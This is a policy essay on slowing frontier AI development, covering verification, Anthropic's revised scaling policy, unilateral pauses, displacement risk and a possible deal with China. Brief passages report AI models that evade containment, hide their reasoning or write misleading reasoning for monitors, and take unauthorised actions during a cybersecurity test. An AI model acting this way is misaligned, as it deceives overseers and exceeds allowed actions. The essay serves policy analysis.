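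Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects, followed by intelligence gathering. Governments could offer whistleblowers anonymous channels, asylum for their families and large rewards. A US programme for reporting financial crimes, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews and international search warrants rank lower. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested one. A similar power to inspect data centres might go unused for the same political reasons.

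Automated code review is the highest-ranked check on declared organisations, ahead of resident auditors. For declared chips, reviewing training runs for unfamiliar methods ranks first. A secret project might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of it. Large clusters are the easiest to monitor, so inspectors could notice the new method there even if they had missed the research.

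Whistleblowing intrudes very little on people not involved in a violation, but some of the other mechanisms would affect far more people. To catch AI systems doing banned research, classifiers would have to scan the prompts and outputs of everyone who uses a capable model. Researchers at high-risk organisations might have monitoring software on their work devices and, under the strictest rules, work in secured rooms without their phones. They might also have to submit their plans before starting and their results before publishing.

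Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could harm permitted work by applying the rules badly. He deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban, so the harm to science is hard to estimate. It could be large for universities, where many researchers work with only a few chips and publish everything they find. A narrow ban would harm them less but would leave more ways to reduce the computing power that training needs.

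The benefit of a research ban could also be large. Scher guesses, speculatively by his own account, that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If research fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would rise by about 12% a year instead of tripling. The number of chips needed for a dangerous project would then take about 21 years to fall tenfold, compared with 2.1 years without the ban.

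That calculation assumes that research still depends on people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and anyone who recruited them for a secret project would risk hiring a whistleblower. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project would need chips and a capable model but hardly any staff. Scher suggests preventing the development of such models, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so that may no longer be possible. Governments could still try to keep the most capable models' weights from spreading, but they would depend even more on finding secret data centres, which Scher considers the hardest part of verification.

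## Restraint by one developer or one state

Governments would probably need years to set up inspections that could catch hidden projects, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to any. A single company or country could slow down without waiting for the others. Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether this would reduce the danger, leave it unchanged, or increase it by putting less careful developers in the lead.

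### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards required at each one. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

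The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

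On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned stricter ones, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Instead, it promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for a developer not to pause alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it was written.

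In a post accompanying the revision, Anthropic (2026) added practical reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. The federal government had done little about AI safety, and a company could not achieve some of the security that later thresholds might require on its own. Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason to deny crossing it.

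Version 3.0 still promised delays in two situations, both involving models that could do the work of large research teams or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. The promise would lapse if it lost its lead.
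- If Anthropic had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, it would wait until its own safeguards were as good.

One careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both promises, so they are least likely to apply in a close race, the kind that worries Anthropic most. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that freedom is a much weaker assurance than a commitment to pause. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and the latest listed version, 3.4, has been in effect since July (Anthropic, 2026).

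### How critics responded

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it was better for Anthropic to drop its promise openly than to keep it and fall behind, or to keep it in name and later use the exception. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw less of a loss than other critics did.

They still see a cost in not pausing, because a pause by a leading company would have been a credible sign that it thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's outline of a federal law, published nine months after the revision, partly meets this criticism.

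Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the policy because she thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that current chatbots cause.

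The dispute became more public on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when *The MisAnthropic Statement* was published. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and cites the abandoned commitment to pause as one of its main charges. The Center for AI Safety's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that the nonprofit joined the coalition.

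The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them, but "quietly" is hard to defend because the company published the new policy with a long explanation. The signatories include Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both distrust Anthropic but presumably want very different things from it, and the statement does not include a request that the company stop.

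### Whether one company should stop anyway

Some critics want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop frontier AI development even if their rivals continue. Supporters call this "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA, and Häggström is one of them. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, have defended it.

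A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if a careful company stays in front, b the chance if it stops and a less careful rival leads, and c the chance if its example persuades the others to slow down. Stopping alone reduces the risk if the probability of persuading them is greater than

(b − a)/(b − c).

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 15% and c is 5%. If the careful company's lead keeps the risk, a, down to 10%, stopping makes sense only if the company has a better than even chance of persuading the others. If the company is hardly safer than its rivals, so that a is 14%, any chance above 10% is enough.

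Anthropic's case for continuing therefore depends on its being much safer than its competitors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate, and anyone who agrees should expect little to be lost if it stopped alone. The formula leaves out the time gained by stopping, but with several companies so close together, that would be at most a few months. If a company in second place stopped, frontier development might not slow at all.

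Leading companies can survive a few weeks of restraint. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But both companies were responding to their own accidents, and neither of the summer's pauses was long enough to test what happens when a company gives up its competitive position. In February an Anthropic executive had said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

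### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating restraint in releasing models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources for Axios and reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which are far more capable than the public ones. The sources say these models are difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

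Some of the employees think researchers can fix these problems. Others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. The sources are anonymous, so their account is better evidence of a serious debate than of how dangerous the models are.

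Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it. It also prevents competitors from distilling the model, which could slow companies that depend on copying. But the developer can still use the model to build the next one. Serving customers uses a large share of a company's chips, and a company that released less might move some of those chips to research, although it would also have less revenue to pay for them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack is a clear example.

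The longer companies keep their best models to themselves, the less governments and rivals know about how fast the frontier is moving. Unless outsiders had access to the companies, a habit of withholding models could also make an agreement to slow down harder to keep, because cheaters gain more when they are discovered late.

Limits on internal use do more to slow development, because employees who can't use a new model freely can't use it to speed up their research. Besides the 14-day wait and the postponed training run, Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

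### Why companies find it hard to slow down together

Anthropic has asked for a joint slowdown more than once. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June 2026 two senior Anthropic staff called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause frontier development temporarily or at least slow it. A joint slowdown would remove much of the companies' fear of falling behind, but they would have to overcome several obstacles first.

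Investors make it harder for one developer to hold back, because training is very expensive and shareholders expect a return. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic has presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, which would make it harder to give up. Employees at the leading companies told Axios they fear that executives will choose profits over safety. The rise in Anthropic's shares after it announced its latest delays suggests that the stock market is more tolerant of delay. But Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors who accept a six-week delay might also react very differently to a year-long one.

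Competitors outside the agreement are a bigger problem. Leicht thinks if even one major developer refused to take part, the world would face almost as much risk as before (Leicht and Singer). This is probably too pessimistic if that developer is well behind, because the others would have some time before it caught up. It is about right for a company at the frontier. Only a government can compel such a company to join, which is why Leicht wants the government to turn any industry consensus into law.

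Antitrust law also discourages AI companies from slowing down together. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices or deprive customers of better products. A promise between AI companies to hold back their next models could look very similar, even if their motive was safety. A company that slows down alone makes no agreement and runs much less legal risk, so the law makes this kind of restraint the easiest, though it is the least effective.

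Even talking about a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. The Associated Press reported that people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They argue that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Public statements of support are weak evidence of a deal, especially since the companies kept releasing models, but the suit gives their lawyers a reason to advise silence.

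Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Altman thought they could do safety work without one. Both could be right, because sharing methods for testing models carries far less legal risk than agreeing on when to train them. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance could protect exchanges of safety research, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the courts, so it might not sufficiently protect companies that wanted to agree on a limit to the pace of development. Leicht warns that the president might also use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem,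 since the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

### How much of its lead the United States could spend

A country's restraint differs from a company's because a government can slow all its developers at once. If only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI or Google would move ahead, and the American lead over China would hardly change. If the US government slowed all American developers, it would be using the country's lead over China to gain time for safety work.

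Rough estimates of the US lead over China range from about six months to a year. Comparisons of released models may understate the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back much stronger systems, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. A lead measured in months can also be misleading when progress is accelerating, because six months of faster progress produces a larger capability gap.

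Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese developers, and the US government wants to keep three months of that lead. If Chinese developers continued at their usual pace, American developers could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year. Both would delay American progress by six months, so the choice depends on whether safety researchers would learn more from current models or from slightly better ones.

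The United States could halt development for longer without losing its lead if China depended on American work. If half of Chinese progress came from studying or copying American models, and that half disappeared when American development stopped, the same six-month lead would last through a 12-month halt. Gan's model gives a similar result, with a follower needing a year to close a six-month gap. But a spy who stole the weights of the best American model could wipe out most of the lead at once. Protection against theft by states is among the safeguards that Anthropic no longer promises to adopt on its own, so a government that wanted to use its lead to slow down would first have to make sure the weights were secure.

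Amodei believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he criticises much else in Amodei's plan (Mowshowitz). Lifland wants a slowdown far longer than any lead could cover, and he thinks an American pause would be valuable mainly for what it could persuade China to do.

### When a one-sided pause could bring China in

A US pause would do more than speeches to ease Beijing's suspicion that a slowdown is meant to keep China behind, because the United States would be giving up part of the advantage that Beijing accuses it of protecting. Speeches can't do much to ease that suspicion, since a government trying to trick its rival would make the same ones. This is one of Lifland's reasons for pausing before the negotiations instead of after them.

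An American pause could persuade China to join if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other does, because Washington would remove Beijing's doubts by moving first. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by continuing whatever the other does, China would use the time to catch up. Singer thinks Beijing's opposition reflects current relations between the two countries more than a permanent position, and that it may soften if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, an American pause would achieve more after such a discovery than before it.

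China would also need to be able to see that the pause was real. One unilateral pause in nuclear testing succeeded and another failed. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited Washington to join him, but the Reagan administration kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed in early 1987. Kennedy's offer was easy to check because other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance. Nobody outside an AI company can easily tell whether it has stopped training, so Washington would have to let Chinese or neutral inspectors confirm the pause, at least by checking that large clusters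 were idle.

The terms of the pause would matter as much as the evidence. Tighter American chip controls during the pause would undo much of its effect. An open-ended pause would reward China for prolonging the talks. A pause of, say, 60 days that continued only if China matched it would limit the loss. On the figures above, 60 days would use up about two of the nine months, and less if Chinese progress also slowed. Washington would also need to say beforehand which Chinese steps would count as matching the pause, such as admitting inspectors to China's largest data centres.

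If China did not respond, the United States would have a smaller lead and less to offer in later negotiations. It would lose more if its companies could not restart quickly, or if researchers had left for countries without a pause. It would still have the results of two months of safety work, and better evidence of whether China was willing to stop than any official statement could provide.

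## How a partial or unverified agreement can favour less careful developers

A pause by the United States alone would shrink its lead over China. An agreement among many countries could similarly set back the members that complied if capable developers stayed outside it or secretly broke it. Critics argue that such an agreement could be worse than none, because it would hold back developers who take safety seriously and let the others overtake them.

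### The argument and its origins

The argument has five steps:

1. An agreement slows only the developers that keep to it.
2. Other developers carry on, because they never joined or because they cheat.
3. Researchers, investors and customers who want the most capable AI move to those developers. This movement is called displacement.
4. Those developers become more likely to build the first dangerous system.
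5. They are less careful or more secretive than the developers that held back, so their system is more likely to cause a disaster.

The argument became well known in September 2023, when the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a survey of the debate, reports that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help.

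In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause. She thought it highly unlikely that every important country would join and comply, because each could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign or by cheating. She expected illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to rent chips abroad over the internet, and the researchers who cared least about safety to join foreign companies, often working remotely from home. She also expected governments outside the pause to encourage AI development while they had a chance to get ahead. Belrose offered these as plausible predictions and did not estimate how many researchers would switch companies or how many chips would be rented.

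She also opposed a pause that covered every country, because she feared that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent global tyranny. Her objection that safety research would stall if researchers could study only models as weak as GPT-4 is weaker now, because a pause today would leave them far more capable models to study.

Some people who worry that a partial agreement would favour less careful developers would still like a global pause. Karnofsky (2023) writes in *We're Not Ready* that he would pause AI development worldwide immediately if it were up to him, but that campaigning for this might produce only a "partial pause". If the rules were full of loopholes, they could become an "honor system" in which people worried about the risks left AI development and everyone else raced ahead. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial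 interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

The argument came up again in November 2026 in the dispute over SURA, the proposal that careful companies stop unilaterally. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that safety measures take money and time, which companies can spare only if they have a lead and some market power, so if the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and that stopping unilaterally would ruin the fallback plan of keeping safety-minded companies in front. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause, and Amodei applies it to authoritarian states.

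### A model with two developers

A simple model shows when the harm from displacement outweighs the benefit of delay. Suppose there are two developers, and let

- p be the probability that the careful developer builds the first dangerous system,
- c be the probability that its system causes a disaster, and
- k be the probability that the careless developer's system causes one.

The total risk is then

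p × c + (1 − p) × k.

For illustration, let p be 0.7, c 5% and k 20%. Without an agreement, the risk is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

Now suppose that an agreement holds back only the careful developer, so that its chance of being first falls to 0.3. The risk rises to

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%.

But an agreement may also delay the first dangerous system and give researchers time to make it safer. If the delay halves both developers' dangers, the risk falls to 7.75%, which is lower than without the agreement even though the careless developer is now the likely winner. To find the break-even point, let f be the share of each danger that remains after the delay:

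f × 15.5% = 9.5%, so f ≈ 0.61.

The delay therefore has to remove at least 39% of both dangers to make up for the change in who is first.

A smaller change in the order needs a smaller improvement in safety. If R is the risk without an agreement, the agreement reduces the risk as long as the careful developer's new chance of being first is above

(k − R/f) / (k − c).

| Reduction in both dangers | Careful developer's chance of being first must stay above |
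|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 7% |

If the delay removed more than 52.5% of both dangers, the agreement would help even if the careless developer were certain to be first.

If the careless developer ignores the new safety research, however, it alone contributes 0.7 × 20% = 14% to the risk after the reversal. That is more than the original 9.5%, so the agreement would increase the risk no matter how safe the careful developer became. If the delay halved only the careful developer's danger, the agreement would increase the risk once that developer's chance of being first fell below 60%. Safety methods developed during a slowdown must therefore reach the developers who stay outside it, for example through publication, and must be cheap enough for them to use.

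Decker's argument also suggests that a careful company might have to cut corners because its lead was shrinking. If that raised its own danger from 5% to 10%, the total risk would be 13%, even if the company was still as likely as before to be first. Secrecy could also make the careless developer more dangerous, because outsiders could not find its mistakes. If that developer's danger, k, rose to 30% after the reversal, the delay would have to cut both dangers by 58% instead of 39%.

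But the two developers may not differ so much. If k were only 10% from the start, the risk would be 6.5% without an agreement and 8.5% after the reversal, and the delay would need to remove only 24% of both dangers. The most serious AI accidents that became public in 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the gap is small, since a secretive developer could have had similar accidents without telling anyone.

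The reversal in the example is also large. The careful developer should stay in front if the pause is shorter than its lead, especially if its followers depend on copying its models. A pause much longer than the lead could change the order completely.

### Design faults that cause the harm

If some countries stay outside an agreement, the researchers and money it displaces can move there. The countries that matter most are those with enough chips and skilled people to reach the frontier soon, so an agreement could work for a while without most of the world. Members can offer the important non-members something in return for joining, or refuse to sell them chips. Offers require money or political concessions, while a refusal gives non-members a stronger reason to build their own chip industry.

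Stopping illegal laboratories from renting chips abroad, as in Belrose's example, requires a different approach. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and refuse to run forbidden training. Customers would lose some privacy, and the checks would fail if a large cloud company outside the agreement accepted the work. The American restrictions on chips that Chinese customers rent abroad show that governments are willing to regulate this trade, although so far they have done so to win the AI race.

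If nobody verifies an agreement, it restrains honest developers and lets dishonest ones get ahead. Inspections reduce the problem but expose secrets and take time to set up. Governments could instead begin with promises they can already check, such as keeping certain large clusters switched off. This would be safer to join than a broad agreement based on trust, but it would slow development less.

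An agreement can also limit the wrong activity. Karnofsky's examples are a ban on large training runs that ignores post-training and better algorithms, and a rule that restricts releasing models but not training them. Belrose expects companies to exploit the definition of a frontier model, perhaps by training a network with fewer parameters and using them more efficiently. A developer that followed the agreement's purpose would then fall behind one that followed only its wording.

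Negotiators could cover more activities, but each addition would require more inspectors and interfere with more harmless research. They could also let a technical body revise the rules as methods changed. The rules would need revising anyway, because a fixed compute threshold weakens over time. But governments would be signing up to rules they had not yet seen, and companies would find it harder to plan.

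Exemptions for secret or military work could move development to where outsiders see least. A government that stopped its companies from training frontier models could hire their researchers for a classified project and still believe it was complying with the agreement. Even a small exemption might be enough for this, because a military data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, about every three days.

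The obvious remedy is to apply the same limits to armed forces. Inspectors could at least count the chips at a military site and measure its power use, but some governments would refuse to admit them. A government that insisted on a military exemption could agree to limit it to a small, fixed number of chips. That would reduce the harm, but rivals would still have to trust the government not to keep other chips elsewhere.

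An agreement can create false confidence. A government that believes its rivals have stopped may spend less on intelligence and on defences against AI attacks, and may be slower to believe evidence of cheating. It could guard against this by publishing what inspectors cannot detect, testing inspectors with hidden projects and keeping its other defences. These measures would cost money, and publishing weaknesses would help cheaters and give opponents of the agreement a reason to leave it.

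### The Biological Weapons Convention

The best-known example of a major power secretly breaking a ban is the Soviet Union's violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official custodians, with the United States and Britain. According to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*, the convention did not allow inspections, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme since the convention began.

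Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Thousands of people worked on its weapons programme, yet the Soviet government kept it secret for years. Kanadjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, left for the United States in 1992. *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, recounts that the American and British governments were still openly challenging Russia about the programme in 1993, and that Western experts had been unable to visit some of the defence ministry's facilities.

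The secret programme also endangered people living nearby. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Secrecy made it harder for doctors to learn the cause and for outsiders to demand better precautions, as we would expect from the argument about secretive AI developers.

But there is little sign that the convention caused displacement. In November 1969, more than two years before he signed the convention, President Nixon decided to end American research on offensive biological weapons (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The Soviet Union had secretly started FERMENT, a programme that used genetic engineering to develop weapons, before the convention took effect in March 1975 (*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). The Soviet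 programme would probably have continued without the convention.

The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could be wrong about Soviet compliance and still defend itself. A government that was wrong about a rival's secret AI project might not have such protection. The case is therefore strong evidence that governments need to verify an AI agreement, but weak evidence that an unverified one would be worse than none.

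Fear of false confidence can itself do harm. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support for a draft protocol on verifying the convention, partly because it thought the protocol would create a false impression that an international organisation could detect weapons programmes (*The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*). The American doubts had some basis, because the same material and equipment can serve medicine or weapons. But the convention still has no verification measures, and suspicion remains. The United States questions whether Russia and China have fully ended their old programmes, and Russia accuses the United States of forbidden research in other countries (*The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control*). Weak inspections with clearly stated limits might have been better than none.

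### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better test of what happens when an agreement limits the wrong activity. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers, with the American, British and Japanese totals in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. For cruisers, which are smaller warships, it limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, and its guns, so each navy could build as many as it wanted.

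The navies responded by building cruisers up to the permitted size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit for cruiser fleets, and the United States, Britain and Japan capped theirs only in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, eight years after the original agreement. A limit on pretraining could similarly lead AI companies to put more money into post-training, and eight years would be far too long to wait for an amendment.

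The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Foreign governments could count large ships fairly easily but had more trouble weighing them, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. The cheating gave Japan and Italy somewhat better ships but did not overturn the balance between the fleets. A comparable violation in AI could matter much more if a small research advantage helped a developer improve its next model.

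Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. It then secretly built *Yamato* and *Musashi*, battleships of nearly twice the treaty's maximum size. Its exit fits the argument that a state will eventually leave an agreement if it values an advantage more. While the treaty was in force, Japan built close to its limits and the United States let its fleet fall well below them, so American restraint helped Japan narrow the gap.

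But the treaty did not require the United States to build so little, and Congress authorised construction up to the limits in March 1934, before Japan gave notice. While the treaty lasted, it limited Japan's battleships to three fifths of the American total. The United States had a much larger economy and could probably have outbuilt Japan without a treaty, but at great expense. The two-year notice period also gave Japan's rivals time to respond. In AI, a departing country might need only months to pull ahead, so a notice period would help only if that country's chips stayed under inspection until the period ended.

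### Where the argument applies and where it proves too much

The argument is strongest against a long pause by a few careful companies with a careless rival close behind. The rival would probably take the lead, and nobody could make it use the safety research the others produced. The argument is much weaker against a short pause that the United States imposes on all its developers, because American researchers could not avoid it by moving to another American company, and China would still be behind when the pause ended.

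In Karnofsky's examples, the details of a pause matter more than whether it is partial. He thought a US law that stopped training above the level of the best existing models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, no agreement abroad and no limits on chips or algorithms. Such a law would need fairly broad public support, and he hoped it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He expected a pause to do harm if it rested on executive orders that the next president would probably cancel and that officials enforced unevenly, but he had little confidence in either judgement.

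The argument goes too far if it counts against every rule that someone might evade. Any safety test takes time, so a developer gains something by skipping it. By that reasoning, governments should not regulate AI at all, and Anthropic should not even wait 14 days before using a new model for research. In the 2023 debate, the policy researcher David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good without achieving everything their drafters wanted. According to Alexander, Manheim cited arms control agreements and successful bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. Those bans faced weaker incentives to cheat than an AI agreement would, but they show that a rule need not be harmful just because some parties evade it.

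Rival companies can also use the argument against one another. Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's fallback plan amounts in practice to saying "we are the good guys" and concluding that the good guys should accelerate. If every developer thinks it is more careful than its rivals, all of them will race, and most must be wrong. A company that relies on the argument should therefore have to show outsiders that its systems are less dangerous than its rivals', and by enough to justify how much it speeds up the race.

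Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause with an exit condition, in which a company stops its capability research but resumes training if the others do not follow. The company would move its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, which would give them less reason to join a competitor. It would lose some of its lead, but only for a limited time. Belrose replied to a similar suggestion in 2023 by arguing that people who call a pause a stopgap cannot assume that a global one will follow, and must ask whether the stopgap would be worse than nothing if it didn't. Irving's exit condition answers much of that objection if the company is willing to use it and does not wait too long.

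Mowshowitz, replying to Alexander, accepts that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could damage the fallback plan but expects reasonable ones to help it overall. Grace (2026) goes further in *Live disagreements with people around me*, arguing that badly designed regulation will often slow AI down more than intended, and that this is a tiny harm compared with the danger of regulating too little. This is a good reply to someone who fears losing the benefits of AI for a few years, but it does not answer the argument about displacement, because a rule that slows only careful developers can increase the danger.

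### What data on staff and compute could show

Much of the disagreement comes down to how much AI development would move. Researchers could measure this with a displacement rate:

displacement rate = increase in frontier work outside the agreement ÷ reduction inside it.

Suppose members took 100,000 chips out of frontier training and outsiders used 20,000 more than they otherwise would have. The displacement rate would be 20%, and the world total would still fall by 80,000. At a rate of 100%, the agreement would change who did frontier work without reducing the total. Economists use a similar ratio, called carbon leakage, to study whether climate rules move pollution abroad.

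Researchers would probably move to developers outside the agreement faster than installed chips would, because they can accept a foreign job within weeks, while inspectors would notice chips leaving a data centre. New chips are easier to redirect, because a manufacturer that lost its customers inside the agreement would look for others outside it. Governments could track researchers through employment and visa records, and chips through sales and cloud contracts. They would also need records from before the agreement to estimate how many people and chips would have moved without it.

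Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is a small early test of the fear of displacement. That fear would look more justified if many researchers left for companies that were still training, or if customers switched to them in large numbers. If few did, a short pause would look safer, but this would be little evidence about a halt lasting years. Anthropic could also test Irving's idea by reporting how many of the staff it reassigned to safety work have stayed.

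Even excellent data on staff and compute could show only how an agreement changed each developer's chance of being first, not how dangerous each developer's system would be, which is also part of the model. Researchers would need comparable safety tests and incident reports from developers inside and outside the agreement to estimate that danger, and the most secretive developers are the least likely to provide them.

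## Bringing in reluctant states and punishing violations

An agreement to slow AI development would fail without the United States or China, and neither government currently wants one. Negotiators would have to make joining more attractive or refusing less so, and then find penalties for cheating that the other parties would be willing to impose.

### Trading throttling for pacing

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten China with throttling (deliberately holding it back) and to drop that threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace their development.

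Chinese officials and experts may be thinking of the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American visitor to Beijing recalls pointing out to a counterpart there how slowly Washington and Moscow had moved towards coordinating on nuclear weapons, which took them over ten years from the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

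The better the deal is for China, the smaller the threat has to be. Let A be what China expects to gain by joining, N what it expects from staying out, and T the loss it expects from throttling if it refuses. China joins if

A > N − T.

Suppose refusing the deal, before any penalty, is worth 50 to China (N = 50). If the deal preserved the American lead and was worth only 20 to China, the expected loss from refusing, T, would have to exceed 30 for China to join. If both countries could advance to the same ceiling and China valued that deal at 40, T would only have to exceed 10. But T depends on how likely Beijing thinks Washington is to carry out its threat. If Beijing saw only a one-in-four chance, the throttling would have to inflict a loss of more than 40 for T to exceed 10.

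Washington would also have to choose which goods to restrict. Restricting AI chips would slow Chinese AI development even if Beijing still refused to sign, but China already can't buy the best American chips and is trying to do without the others. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Chinese regulators told the country's technology giants to stop buying one of Nvidia's processors. Restricting ordinary goods would hurt China more, but it would also hurt the United States. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade, though a temporary restriction would cost less.

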